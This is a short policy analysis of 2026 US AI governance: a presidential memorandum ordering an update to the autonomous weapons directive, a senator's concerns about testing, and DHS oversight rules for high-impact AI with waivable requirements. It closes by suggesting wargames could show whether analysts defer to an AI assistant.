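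The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum, which replaced one from the Biden administration, as a shift in priority from caution to speed. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discussed it. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public.

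A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the update would prevent attacks on friendly forces, whether by autonomous weapons or because of mistaken targeting recommendations from AI decision aids (Gallego, 2026). He was concerned that a revision might shorten testing to field systems faster. If it does, wargames may become more attractive because they are quick, but they would be a poor replacement for operational tests.

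Civilian departments have rules that depend on how an AI system's output is used. The Department of Homeland Security requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, as MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* explains. The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, for example, safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The policy also applies to the department's intelligence units. But the department's chief AI officer can now waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, by documenting the reasons, as long as the waiver breaks no law or government-wide policy.

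Whether an assistant's output is a "principal basis" for a decision depends on how people use it, so a supplier's description isn't enough to determine it. A wargame could provide some evidence. If analysts in the game write down their own judgement first and then usually replace it with the assistant's, the department has good reason to treat the assistant as high-impact, even if its official role is as a drafting aid.
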